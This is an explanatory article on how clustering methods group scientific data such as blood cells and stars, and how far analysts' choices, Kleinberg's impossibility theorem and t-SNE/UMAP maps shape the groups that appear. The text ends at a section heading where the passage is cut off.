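# Why machine-learning models group scientific data as they do, and whether scientists can find out

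## What does a clustering method do, and what would it mean to explain its groups?

Clustering divides objects into groups by similarity, with no list of groups given in advance. Biologists cluster plants and animals to distinguish species, doctors cluster patients to look for varieties of a disease, and archaeologists cluster finds to tell settlements and periods apart. A clustering program gives each object a group number but no reason for it. Someone has to work out afterwards why the objects in a group ended up together, and "why" can mean several different things.

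### A table of blood cells

Many beginners in the field learn on a small, free data set from the company 10x Genomics, and it has all the parts. It describes 2,700 blood cells from one healthy donor, and each cell is an object. For each cell, a sequencing machine counted molecules of RNA, the working copies that a cell makes of its active genes, and sorted the counts by gene. Each gene is a feature, or one measured quantity describing each object. The table has 32,738 genes, and only 2.6% of its entries are nonzero, according to Galaxy Training Network's *Clustering 3K PBMCs with Scanpy* (2019).

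*Set up the Seurat object*, Satija Lab's tutorial for the analysis program Seurat, shows a corner of this table and then clusters the whole table. Here are the first five cells, with two of the genes and each cell's final group. CD3D is typical of T cells and MS4A1 of B cells, two kinds of immune cell.

| Cell | CD3D | MS4A1 | All molecules | Final group | Name added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
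| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2,419 | 2 | memory CD4 T cells |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 4,903 | 3 | B cells |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 3,147 | 2 | memory CD4 T cells |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2,639 | 1 | CD14+ monocytes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 980 | 6 | natural killer cells |

The usual measure of similarity is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two cells' values for each feature. On these two genes, cells 1 and 2 are √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 apart. Cells 1 and 3, both T cells, are 6 apart. But cell 1 is only 4 from both the monocyte and the natural killer cell, and the distance between those two is zero. Raw counts of two genes are therefore a poor guide to which cells belong together, and analysts do a good deal of work on the table before clustering.

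The Satija Lab programmers first drop cells that look damaged or doubled, which leaves 2,638. They divide each count by the cell's total, multiply by 10,000 and take logarithms. They keep the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells and rescale each gene to the same mean and variance. Then they run a principal component analysis, which replaces the 2,000 values with a few weighted sums chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. They keep ten of these sums as the cell's embedding, a list of numbers computed for each object so that distances between lists represent similarity. The clustering step uses the embeddings to sort the cells into nine groups, which the programmers name by looking up genes that immunologists associate with known cell types.

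A classification method, by contrast, learns from labelled examples and assigns new objects to groups that already have names. In *Massively parallel digital transcriptional profiling of single cells*, Zheng, Terry and colleagues (2017) used both classification and clustering on a larger sample of about 68,000 blood cells from one donor. For the classification, they purified ten kinds of cell from the same donor's blood, derived 11 average reference profiles from them, and gave every cell the name of the profile it matched best. For the clustering, they ran a method called k-means without using any names.

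### k-means, step by step

The analyst fixes the number of groups, k, beforehand. The method then tries to place k centres and divide the objects among them so that this sum is as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of feature values for object i, c(i) is the centre of that object's group, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The sum is the total squared distance from each object to its group's centre. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the program alternates between assigning each object to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of the objects assigned to it. Neither step can raise the sum, and the program stops when no object changes group.

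Five of the tutorial's cells have CD3D counts of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 10. If k is 2 and the centres start at 0 and 1, the cell with count 0 is assigned to the first centre and the other four to the second. Each centre then moves to the mean of its group, which puts the second at 5.25 and makes the sum of squared distances 48.75. The cell with count 1 is now nearer to the centre at 0, so it switches, and the sum falls to about 25.2 once the centres are updated. In the next round the cell with count 3 switches too, giving the groups {0, 1, 3} and {7, 10} and a sum of about 9.2. After that, no cell switches.

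On larger data, the program may stop at a division that another round can't improve, even though a better one exists, so the result can depend on where the centres started. The method works best when the groups are roughly round and similar in size, according to Biolab's textbook chapter *Clustering and the Explanation of Clusters*.

### What counts as a group

In k-means, a group consists of the objects that are closer to its centre than to any other group's centre. Other families of methods define groups differently.

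Hierarchical clustering starts with each object in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The distance between two groups may be the distance between their nearest members, the distance between their farthest members, or an average distance between members. The merges form a tree. The analyst cuts the tree at a chosen height, and objects that merged below that height belong to the same group.

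In density-based clustering, a group is a crowded region of any shape, bounded by emptier space. For DBSCAN, the best-known method of this kind, the analyst chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. DBSCAN links neighbouring objects that each have enough neighbours within the radius, then adds any other objects within the radius of these. It labels the rest as noise and leaves them ungrouped.

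Graph-based clustering links each object to its nearest neighbours and then discards most of the distances. A group is a set of objects with many links among themselves and few to the rest. The nine groups of blood cells come from Louvain, a method of this kind that moves cells between groups as long as doing so increases the excess of links within groups over the number expected by chance.

In neural-network clustering, researchers train a network, which is a model made of many layers of simple adjustable calculations, to produce the embedding. They often train it to compress each object into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the original. A group is then a set of objects whose lists are close together. Training determines which objects end up close, without anyone writing down a rule.

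These ideas can disagree even about data simple enough to judge by eye. One example is a round cloud of points with a wide ring of points around it. A density-based method with a suitable radius returns the cloud and the ring as separate groups. k-means with two centres cuts across both, which textbooks often present as a failure. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, objects that the points farthest apart lie on opposite sides of the ring, so the ring is a bad group by another reasonable standard. He thinks that most methods "implicitly define their own truth", and that statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster because researchers want different things from one.

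### Two scores

Researchers rely on two numbers to judge a grouping. The first, the silhouette score, compares an object's average distance to the other members of its group, a, with its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and it runs from −1 to 1. Take the cell with count 3 in the groups {0, 1, 3} and {7, 10}. Its distances within the group are 3 and 2, so a = 2.5; its distances to the other group are 4 and 7, so b = 5.5; the score is 3/5.5, or about 0.55. The average over all five cells is about 0.65. Values near 0 mean that an object sits between groups, and negative values mean that it would fit better in another group. Compact, well-separated groups score high, so a ring like the one above scores poorly even when it is easy to see.

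The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings of the same objects agree, corrected for chance. It is calculated from the pairs of objects that each grouping places in the same group. For example, the final groups here are {0, 1, 3} and {7, 10}, and the groups one round earlier were {0, 1} and {3, 7, 10}. The five cells make ten pairs. Each grouping places four pairs in the same group, and two of those pairs are the same in both groupings. If the cells were shuffled at random but the group sizes kept, the expected number of shared pairs would be 4 × 4/10 = 1.6. The most they could share is 4, so the index is (2 − 1.6)/(4 − 1.6), or about 0.17. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Without the correction, the score would be 0.6, because the two groupings treat six of the ten pairs alike.

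### Shortcuts and opacity

A grouping or prediction can be right because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that yields right answers in the data at hand for a reason unrelated to the scientific question. This is also called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner's posture. Suppose a hospital sends patients' blood to the laboratory by courier, while healthy volunteers give theirs down the hall. More of the patients' cells will arrive damaged, and damaged cells have an unusually large share of RNA from the mitochondria, because mitochondrial membranes protect the RNA inside them the longest. A classifier could use that share to separate patients from volunteers very well, even though the difference came from how the blood was transported.

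A method is opaque when its users cannot follow or survey its steps in the way they need, even if nobody is hiding anything. Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya (2025), in *Explainable clustering*, count k-means as a black box, although a person can carry it out by hand, because it calculates distance from all features at once and the program does not report which of them mattered. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Clustering*, describe a lender who clusters loan applicants by age, gender, income and credit score and gets well-separated groups, but still cannot tell which attribute separates them. Neural networks make this worse because the features of their embeddings have no names.

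### Four questions in one

When Zheng and colleagues ran k-means on their 68,000 cells with k set to 10, one of the smallest groups, which they numbered 10, held 0.5% of the cells, or roughly 340. Someone who asks why those cells are grouped could want to know whether there is a group at all, which of the analyst's choices made it, which features the method used, or what real-world process produces the pattern.

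With k set to 10, k-means returns ten groups from almost any table, even one of random numbers, so it is fair to ask whether the groups it finds are real. This matters little when researchers have what Hennig calls a constructive aim and only want to split the data conveniently, as a company does with its customers. He calls their aim realist when they hope to discover a structure that exists independently of them. Anyone looking for cell types has a realist aim, so a cluster is at first only a hypothesis. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities*, a later re-analysis of the 68,000 cells, again formed ten groups. Of the cells it retained, 84.2% had a probability above 0.80 of belonging to their assigned group, but only 55.3% had a probability above 0.90. These probabilities concern the membership of single cells, and testing whether whole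 groups exist requires more elaborate methods.

The analyst's choices can be recorded, at least in principle. Zheng and colleagues used the 1,000 most variable genes and 50 principal components, and chose k = 10 from a plot of the sum of squared distances against k. When they ran Seurat on the same cells, with 469 genes and 22 components, it separated two kinds of naive T cell that their matching against reference profiles had partly mixed up, but it mixed activated T cells with natural killer cells. Even a careful record can leave something out. *Whole blood transcriptomics atlas across human diseases* used the small table of 2,700 cells and reported the same filters, the same ten components and the same setting for how finely to divide the cells as the Satija Lab tutorial, but it found eight groups where the tutorial has nine. Perhaps a default or a software version differed. The different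 count shows that the ninth group depends on something besides the stated settings, not that the group is imaginary.

With only two genes, it is easy to see which features the method used. The squared distance between cells 1 and 2 is 52, of which MS4A1 contributes 36 and CD3D 16. This is harder in the full analysis, where the distance is measured over ten components that each combine 2,000 genes. Analysts usually report a list of genes that differ between the finished groups instead. In the tutorial, CD3D is detected in 92.2% of the cells in group 2 and in 43.2% of all other cells. This comparison describes the group well enough, but it is made after the clustering, and a gene can differ between two groups without having contributed much to forming them.

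The cells in group 10 showed genes typical of B cells, T cells and dendritic cells, a third kind of immune cell, all at once. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the group probably consisted of droplets holding more than one cell. Their instrument encloses cells in tiny droplets and reads out each droplet as though it held a single cell. The pattern may therefore recur in the next sample, and its genes are known, but it would still reflect the instrument rather than a kind of cell in the donor's blood. The Galaxy Training Network tutorial warns that damaged cells may also form a cluster of their own, because damage makes cells of different types resemble one another.

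The list of genes could not distinguish a new cell type from a crowded droplet, since both would produce the same list. The evidence came from outside the clustering, in a separate experiment where Zheng and colleagues mixed human and mouse cells. Any droplet with plenty of RNA from both species had to contain at least two cells. They found eight such droplets among 1,012, and doubled the rate to 1.6% to allow for pairs from the same species, which the experiment could not detect. The rate rose steadily with the number of cells recovered, to an expected 9% or so at the load used for the blood sample. From the shares of B cells, dendritic cells and T cells in the blood, they then calculated how often the detectable combinations should occur. They got 0.36% for a B cell with a dendritic cell and 0.3% for all three together, which is roughly consistent with a group of 0.5%. By the same calculation,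 most crowded droplets contain only T cells. These droplets have no unusual mixture of genes, so they would go unnoticed in the large T-cell groups.

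## How much of a grouping comes from the data and how much from the method?

Zheng and colleagues traced one odd group of blood cells to their instrument. An analyst's choices can also create, move or remove a group, as an example with four points shows. The points are (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3), the corners of a rectangle. The analyst runs k-means with k set to 2, which looks for the two groups with the smallest sum of squared distances from each point to its group's centre. Splitting left from right puts every point 1.5 from its centre, so the sum is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Splitting bottom from top puts every point 2 from its centre, so the sum is 16. Every other division gives a sum above 16, so the best grouping is left against right.

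Now suppose someone records the second coordinate in a unit half as large, which doubles its numbers. The points become (0,0), (0,6), (4,0) and (4,6). Splitting left from right now gives a sum of squared distances to the group means of 4 × 3² = 36, while splitting bottom from top still gives 16. The best split is now bottom from top instead of left from right, although the four objects have not changed.

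The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to the same variance, as the Satija Lab programmers did with their genes, so that the result no longer depends on units. But this turns the rectangle into a square. The two splits then fit the data equally well, and the program has to break the tie by something irrelevant, such as the order of the rows. Rescaling is also a choice to give every feature equal weight, so a gene whose counts vary only through measurement noise gets as much weight as one that separates T cells from B cells.

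The starting centres can change the grouping even when the units stay fixed. In the original rectangle, an analyst can pick two of the four points as starting centres in six ways. Four of these lead to the best split. The other two, such as (0,0) with (0,3), lead to bottom against top, and there the program stops, because every point is already nearest to its own centre. A single random start therefore gives the worse answer one time in three. To avoid this, analysts run k-means from many starts and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their centres.

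### Distances between objects with many features

The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of unit. Suppose three cells have counts of (1, 2, 3), (10, 20, 30) and (3, 2, 1) for the same three genes. By Euclidean distance, the first cell is close to the third (2.8) and far from the second (33.7). By correlation, which compares only the pattern of counts across genes, the first and second cells are identical and the third is their opposite. Correlation is the better guide if the second cell merely yielded more RNA, but it discards relevant information if the amount of RNA helps distinguish the cell types.

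Another problem is that distances between objects become nearly equal when there are thousands of features. Suppose each feature takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. For two random objects, the squared difference in one feature has a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. The squared distance is the sum of these differences over all p features. Its mean grows in proportion to p, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √p, because large and small differences partly cancel. The standard deviation divided by the mean is therefore about 1.18/√p, which is 84% for two features and 2.6% for 2,000. With 2,000 features, a typical pair of objects is about 18.3 apart, and nearly every pair is between 17.5 and 19 apart. An object's nearest neighbour is then hardly closer than any other object, so a small change in how the data are prepared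 can make a different object the nearest.

Adding features can hide groups when those features have nothing to do with the groups. If two groups differ by 0.2 in just one of the 2,000 features, the difference adds only 0.04 to the squared distance, too little to notice when that distance averages 333 and has a standard deviation of about 9. If they differ by 0.2 in every feature, the differences add 80, and the groups are far apart. Genes also rise and fall together, so a table of 2,000 genes behaves like one with far fewer independent features. Both facts help explain why analysts select variable genes and condense them into a few principal components before they measure any distance. However, the components preserve the largest variation, which may not be what separates the groups.

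In *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) added up to 1,536 irrelevant features to simulated data with five known groups. When they used the silhouette score and three similar scores to choose the number of groups, all four did poorly except in the easiest version of the task. The irrelevant features are probably only part of the reason, because the simulated data also contained many extreme values, which made some of these scores perform worse even without the extra features.

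### How much results vary on one data set

*Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such choices matter for 3,286 stars of the Milky Way. The stars belong to globular clusters, dense balls of stars that formed together, and a telescope survey had measured up to 19 chemical elements in each star. Earlier studies of stars from this survey each found a different number of groups, and several concluded that nobody could cluster the data with confidence.

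Chang and colleagues listed the options an astronomer could reasonably defend: three sets of elements, two ways to fill in missing values, 12 ways to reduce the number of dimensions (including not doing so), seven versions of the clustering methods, and from 2 to 30 groups. Together these allow 14,616 analyses, before counting the thresholds for discarding poor measurements. They narrowed the list and then repeatedly drew two random subsets of the stars, prepared each in a randomly chosen way, clustered both, and calculated the adjusted Rand index on the stars the subsets shared.

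The most stable result had only two groups, which mostly reproduced the known division between iron-rich and iron-poor stars. Chang and colleagues wanted to find something new, so they took the next most stable result, eight groups from k-means. They judged four of the eight robust enough to interpret. One of those four contained every star of the globular cluster NGC 0104, and another contained 98.8% of the stars of the globular cluster NGC 6121. Astronomers had assigned stars to these clusters by position, while k-means had used only their chemistry, so the match is good evidence that these two groups do not come from the method alone. The other four groups depended much more on how the data were prepared or on which stars were in the sample. A single analysis would have returned all eight groups without showing which were robust.

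The number of groups is often the most visible choice, and the scores researchers use to set it disagree with one another. Wycik and colleagues re-analysed 5,000 bone-marrow cells, each described by 32 proteins. Specialists had sorted the cells by hand into 14 populations. The silhouette score and two similar scores were best at seven groups, another was best at 15, and Wycik and colleagues' own procedure selected ten. The seven-group result put two kinds of T cell and some natural killer cells in one group. The ten groups agreed better with the hand sorting, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 or 0.84 depending on the clustering method, compared with at most 0.63 for the groupings the older scores selected. But the search covered only 7 to 17 groups, so the silhouette score might have been even better with fewer than seven.

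The same thing happened with 1,358 mouse stem cells collected on four days as they began to specialise. The silhouette score was highest at two groups, again the minimum, while the new procedure supported four, matching the four days. This match shows that the groups follow time, but they may not be four kinds of cell, because the cells change gradually and the experimenters chose the days.

Some methods have settings that indirectly determine the number of groups. *One note in three* (2026) describes using such a method to group 618 findings about AI scribes, programs that draft doctors' notes. Changing only the seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, gave 17, 20 and 21 groups. Trying 24 combinations of three settings gave between 17 and 54 groups and left between 33 and 119 findings ungrouped. Before reading any of the groups, the researchers had decided that they wanted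 between 6 and 16. No combination gave a number in that range, so they kept the closest, 17. The findings limited how many groups were possible, but the choice of 17 also depended a good deal on how many the researchers thought would be convenient.

Random choices alone can move many objects to different groups. *ibUMAP* (2026) analysed 56,962 cells five times with the same data and settings but without fixing the random seed. Each run used UMAP, which places objects in a space of few dimensions and distorts some distances, and then grouped the cells with a density-based method. The runs produced between 37 and 45 groups. For a typical pair of runs, the adjusted Rand index was 0.61, and about 21% of the cells changed group even after the groups were matched as well as possible. The distances between cells hardly changed, with a typical correlation of 0.94 between runs, so small movements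 near the edges of groups can evidently reassign many cells. Geneticists who group people by ancestry also know this problem, and according to *Clumppling 2.0* they commonly run their programs many times and look for patterns that recur.

Disagreement between runs may mean that the data contain no clear groups. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026), k-means divided random numbers into groups with distinct average profiles, which a psychologist could easily have taken for personality types. Different starts agreed poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of only 0.33. Agreement between runs, though, is weak evidence that groups exist. *Physical Activity–Sedentary Behaviour Profiles and Co-Occurring Lifestyle Behaviours Among Adolescents* divides adolescents into two groups. Different starts agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999, but the silhouette score was a modest 0.294. A single cigar-shaped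 cloud of points would give similar results, because k-means would cut it across the middle every time.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

If so much depends on the method, it would help to know what a good method must do. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treated a clustering method as a function that takes the distances between the objects and returns a grouping. He proposed three conditions:

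- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
- Richness: for every possible grouping of the objects, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- Consistency: if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the function returns the same grouping as before.

Scale invariance is a weaker condition than it may sound. Doubling both coordinates of the rectangle multiplies both costs by four, so k-means still splits left from right. The condition doesn't cover the earlier change of unit, which affected only one coordinate.

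Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three conditions for any set of two or more objects. A short version of the argument starts by supposing that some function does. Richness means that some set of distances makes the function put all the objects in one group. Consistency means it must still do so if those distances shrink, so it returns one group whenever every distance is at most some small number a. Richness also means that another set of distances makes it leave every object in its own group. Every distance is then between groups, and consistency means the grouping must stay the same if those distances grow. The function therefore returns single objects whenever every distance is at least some large number b. If the objects are all exactly a apart, the function returns one group. If all the distances are then multiplied by a number large enough to make them exceed b, it must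 return single objects. But scale invariance means it must still return one group, which is a contradiction.

Excluding those two extreme groupings would not make the three conditions compatible, because Kleinberg's proof works for any two groupings where one subdivides the other. He makes distances tiny within each subgroup, moderate between subgroups of the same group, and large between groups. With these distances, the function must return the coarse grouping. When he scales up all the distances, the moderate ones become large enough to force the fine grouping instead.

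Kleinberg showed that any two of the conditions are compatible, using single linkage, the hierarchical method that repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest members. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness. Stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale invariance, because changing the unit of distance can change the grouping. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data violates only consistency, because moving two groups farther apart can raise the threshold and cause other groups to merge.

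k-means fails consistency as well as richness. Imagine four objects that are each 1 apart from the other three, and a fifth that is 1.2 from all of them. With k set to 2, the best division is the four against the fifth. The sum of squared distances is 1.5, and every other division costs at least 1.7. Now let the four draw together into two very tight pairs, still 1 apart. Keeping the four together costs about 1.0, but joining one pair to the fifth object costs only about 0.96, so the best division changes.

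### Scoring groupings instead

In that example, insisting on the original grouping seems odd, because there are now three obvious groups: two pairs and a single object. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, based their reply to Kleinberg on this point. They accept that shrinking the distances within groups should not make a grouping worse. But another grouping may improve more, and the consistency condition forbids a function from switching to it. In their example, a change of this kind makes a division into three groups better than the original division into six good ones. That can happen when the six groups form three pairs and the pairs move far apart.

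They therefore wrote conditions for a measure that scores a given grouping, rather than for a function that has to choose one. Scale invariance now means that multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Consistency means that the change Kleinberg described never lowers a grouping's score, though other groupings may then score higher. Richness means that every grouping, apart from the two extremes, scores best for some set of distances. They added a fourth condition, that the score must not depend on the identities of the objects, and proved that all four can hold together.

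The proof rests on an example called the relative margin. Each group is represented by one of its members. For every other object, the distance to the nearest representative is divided by the distance to the second nearest, and these ratios are averaged. The relative margin is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives, and a lower value means a better grouping. In the rectangle, splitting left from right scores 0.6 and splitting bottom from top scores 0.75. After the change of unit, the scores are about 0.67 and 0.55, so the preferred split changes here too, in this case from left-right to bottom-top.

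Ackerman and Ben-David show that a theory of clustering need not contradict itself, but their conditions don't determine which grouping is right. They offer other measures that also satisfy these conditions. One divides the largest step needed to travel between points in the same group by the smallest distance between groups, and it suits a thin ring of points far better than the relative margin does.

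Another way around the theorem is to return a tree of nested groups, so that a group and its subgroups can both appear. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that infinitely many methods satisfy versions of Kleinberg's conditions adapted to trees. These include a form of single linkage that can merge more than two groups at once, but not the corresponding forms of several other popular methods, such as average linkage. The methods that satisfy the conditions can produce very different trees, but any finite collection of them agrees on groups that are far enough apart. This fits what happened with the stars, where only some groups survived most changes of method.

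### Are there true clusters?

Wycik and colleagues rated a grouping of bone-marrow cells higher the more closely it matched the hand sorting. Researchers often test clustering methods this way, taking the labels as the right answer. Someone who sorted the same cells by stage of development, or by response to a drug, might need different groups.

In their draft *Clustering*, Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009) asked whether any general procedure could compare the quality of clustering methods. They saw the main obstacle as having to judge a method without knowing why the user is clustering the data. In the published version, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) called for a catalogue of clustering problems and considered it impossible to find one algorithm that is best in every field. *Cluster LOCO* (He and Allen, 2026) summarises the uses that von Luxburg and colleagues distinguish: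 preparing data for another step, exploring it for hypotheses, and confirming a proposed grouping. If the purpose is to compress data, for example, an analyst can measure how much information the groups lose.

Usefulness is a less satisfactory test for researchers who want to discover what kinds of things exist. A division of patients may predict who responds to a drug even if the patients vary continuously and the dividing line is arbitrary. Hennig argues that researchers must first say what kind of group they mean. They might want groups whose members are all close together, groups separated by empty space, or groups that one typical member can represent. These aims can conflict, as they did for the ring around the cloud. Once researchers have chosen, they can pick a method to match and check whether its groups have the properties they asked for. They then don't need to assume a single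 true grouping, but they can still be wrong, because the data may not contain the kind of group they specified.

The better way to group the four points depends on what their coordinates represent. If the coordinates are the positions of four villages in kilometres, and the aim is to place two clinics near the villages, both coordinates need the same unit and it is better to split the points into left and right. If the coordinates are the temperature and weight of four patients, the data don't determine how many kilograms should count as much as one degree. A doctor would have to decide that based on what the groups are for.

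## Can a two-dimensional map show whether groups are real?

The four points of the rectangle lie in a plane, so anyone can draw them and look at the gaps. Blood cells described by 2,000 genes are harder to draw, so biologists usually make a map of them with a program that places each cell as a dot in the plane and tries to put similar cells close together. The dots tend to form islands with empty space between them, which can look like evidence that the cell types are separate kinds.

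The simplest map plots cells by their first two principal components. But most single-cell papers contain a map made with t-SNE (2008) or UMAP (2018), according to *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who study glial cells. Analysts typically run either method on a few dozen principal components instead of the raw gene measurements.

### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE first turns distances into shares. For each object i, every other object j gets the share

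p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j, σᵢ is a width that the program sets for object i, and the sum runs over all objects except i. The shares add up to 1, so we can read each one as the probability that an object is i's neighbour. Suppose there are only two other cells, a near one at a squared distance of 1 and a far one at 9, and 2σᵢ² is 4. The exponentials are about 0.779 and 0.105, so the near cell gets 88% and the far cell 12%.

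The analyst sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each object should have and is often about 30. (Precisely, it is 2 to the power of the entropy of the shares, or 1.44 in the example.) The program then finds the width that gives each object this perplexity. Objects in sparser regions get larger widths, so the map loses most of the information about how dense each region was.

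Next, the program averages the shares in the two directions and divides by the number of objects, n:

Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

It calculates a matching set of numbers for the dots in the plane, using a different function of distance:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where yᵢ is the position of dot i and the sum runs over all pairs. This function falls much more slowly than the exponential, which leaves room in the plane for objects that are moderately far apart. It can also stretch gaps. If the near dot in the example is at a distance of 1, the far dot has to be at about 3.7, instead of 3, to reproduce the ratio of 88 to 12 (ignoring the averaging).

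Finally, the program moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ)

For the first few hundred steps, t-SNE usually multiplies every Pᵢⱼ by a constant, which pulls neighbours into clumps. This is called early exaggeration. The algorithm stops near an arrangement that no small movement improves, so different starting positions can lead to different maps. The mismatch increases a lot when two close neighbours end up far apart (large P, small Q), but only a little when two distant objects end up close together. Methods of this kind therefore favour local structure at the expense of accurate large distances, as *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) explains.

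UMAP links each object to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. It gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much farther away the neighbour is than the object's closest one. Then it arranges the dots so that linked objects lie close together and other objects lie apart. Its measure of mismatch, the cross-entropy, scores each pair separately on whether the two are neighbours, while t-SNE divides a fixed total among all pairs, so a larger share for one pair leaves less for the others. In practice the two methods have similar strengths and weaknesses.

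### The same map from different data

Mathematicians first asked whether t-SNE shows groups that exist in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that early exaggeration pulls the dots of each well-separated group together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that this result doesn't rule out the groups landing on top of one another, and gives a fuller proof that they end up apart. So if the data contain compact groups with wide gaps between them, the map should show separate islands.

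Someone looking at a map needs the reverse: if there are islands, are there well-separated groups? Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that this does not follow. Their argument depends on what happens when the same constant C is added to every squared distance. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) is then multiplied by exp(−C/2σᵢ²):

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) × exp(−C/2σᵢ²)

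The extra factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The shares are therefore unchanged at any given width, and the program selects the same widths. After that it uses only the shares, so it can produce the same set of maps.

In the example, adding 1,000 turns the squared distances of 1 and 9 into 1,001 and 1,009. The far cell was three times as far away as the near one, and is now only 1.004 times as far. The shares are still 88% and 12%, and the far dot on the map is still 3.7 times as far away as the near one. If the near cell belonged to the same group and the far cell to another, the silhouette score would fall from 0.67 to 0.004.

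Objects with such distances are easy to construct. Each object gets one new feature of its own, set to √(C/2) for that object and to 0 for all the others. Any two objects then differ in two of the new features, each of which adds C/2 to their squared distance.

Using this method, Bergam and colleagues showed that for any data set divided into groups, there is another data set with the same t-SNE maps but a silhouette score as close to 0 as one likes. A map can have a perfect silhouette score of 1 when the score of the data is close to 0. It is therefore a mistake to report a silhouette score calculated from the positions of the dots as a property of the data.

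Bergam and colleagues tried this on the tutorial's 2,638 filtered blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They made an "impostor" dataset by shrinking all the squared distances and adding a constant. Its groups were far less separated, but its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original's. The two UMAP maps were also much alike, except that the clusters were in different places. Analysts usually run a principal component analysis first, which can remove some of the added distance, so they also tested that case on simulated data. The maps no longer matched exactly, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

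The impostor does preserve the order of the distances, because adding a constant doesn't change it. Every cell has the same nearest neighbour as before, the same second nearest, and so on. Independent noise in thousands of features has a similar effect on real measurements. It adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, for the same reason that distances in high dimensions are nearly equal. When Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but t-SNE still correctly showed two islands. They acknowledge that ignoring a constant may help to filter out noise. The islands in a map can therefore come from widely separated groups or from a slight but consistent difference, and the map doesn't show which.

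Very small differences in distance can also produce meaningless islands. Bergam and colleagues proved that any map t-SNE can produce for a given number of objects can also come from objects that are almost equally far apart. They took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got maps with very different shapes. They designed these changes to produce particular pictures, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. But Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, got a false split without designing the data to produce one. He drew 100 random points from a single cloud, a normal distribution of three correlated variables, and UMAP separated them into pieces. When he drew new points and ran UMAP again, he got a different picture.

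### Hidden groups and hidden outliers

A map can also miss groups. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE produced two clear clusters. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared. The added point hardly changed a plot of the first two principal components.

This happens because in high dimensions the middle of the data is close to every point. If n points are all at a squared distance of 1 from one another, their mean is at a squared distance of 1/2 − 1/(2n) from each of them. A point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and receives a large part of their shares, leaving less for members of their own group. At a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible, it receives all of their shares. Bergam and colleagues proved that in this case a data set with a silhouette score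 of 0.42 and one with no groups have the same maps once the extra point is added. In experiments at ordinary perplexities, they found comparable damage, even with 5,000 points. A single added point affected UMAP's maps less, although several could change their islands considerably.

Few real data sets have an object exactly at their mean, but objects between groups are fairly common. Bergam and colleagues added 220 artificial points to a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Each point was an average of a few articles and the centre of a large group. Adding these points halved the map's silhouette score.

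Distant objects cause the opposite problem. When they added 1,100 outliers to the same articles, the islands stayed intact, but t-SNE did not set the outliers apart. Every object's shares add up to 1 however far away the others are, so even the most isolated object has neighbours, and the program has to place its dot near some of theirs. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large t-SNE map, the gap between any dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while a plot of principal components kept most of them apart.

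Even when the islands on a map match real groups, the arrangement of points inside them may mean little. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes a test of t-SNE on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE correctly drew two islands, but a coordinate that varied smoothly across each cap was scattered within each island.

### Could a better map avoid this?

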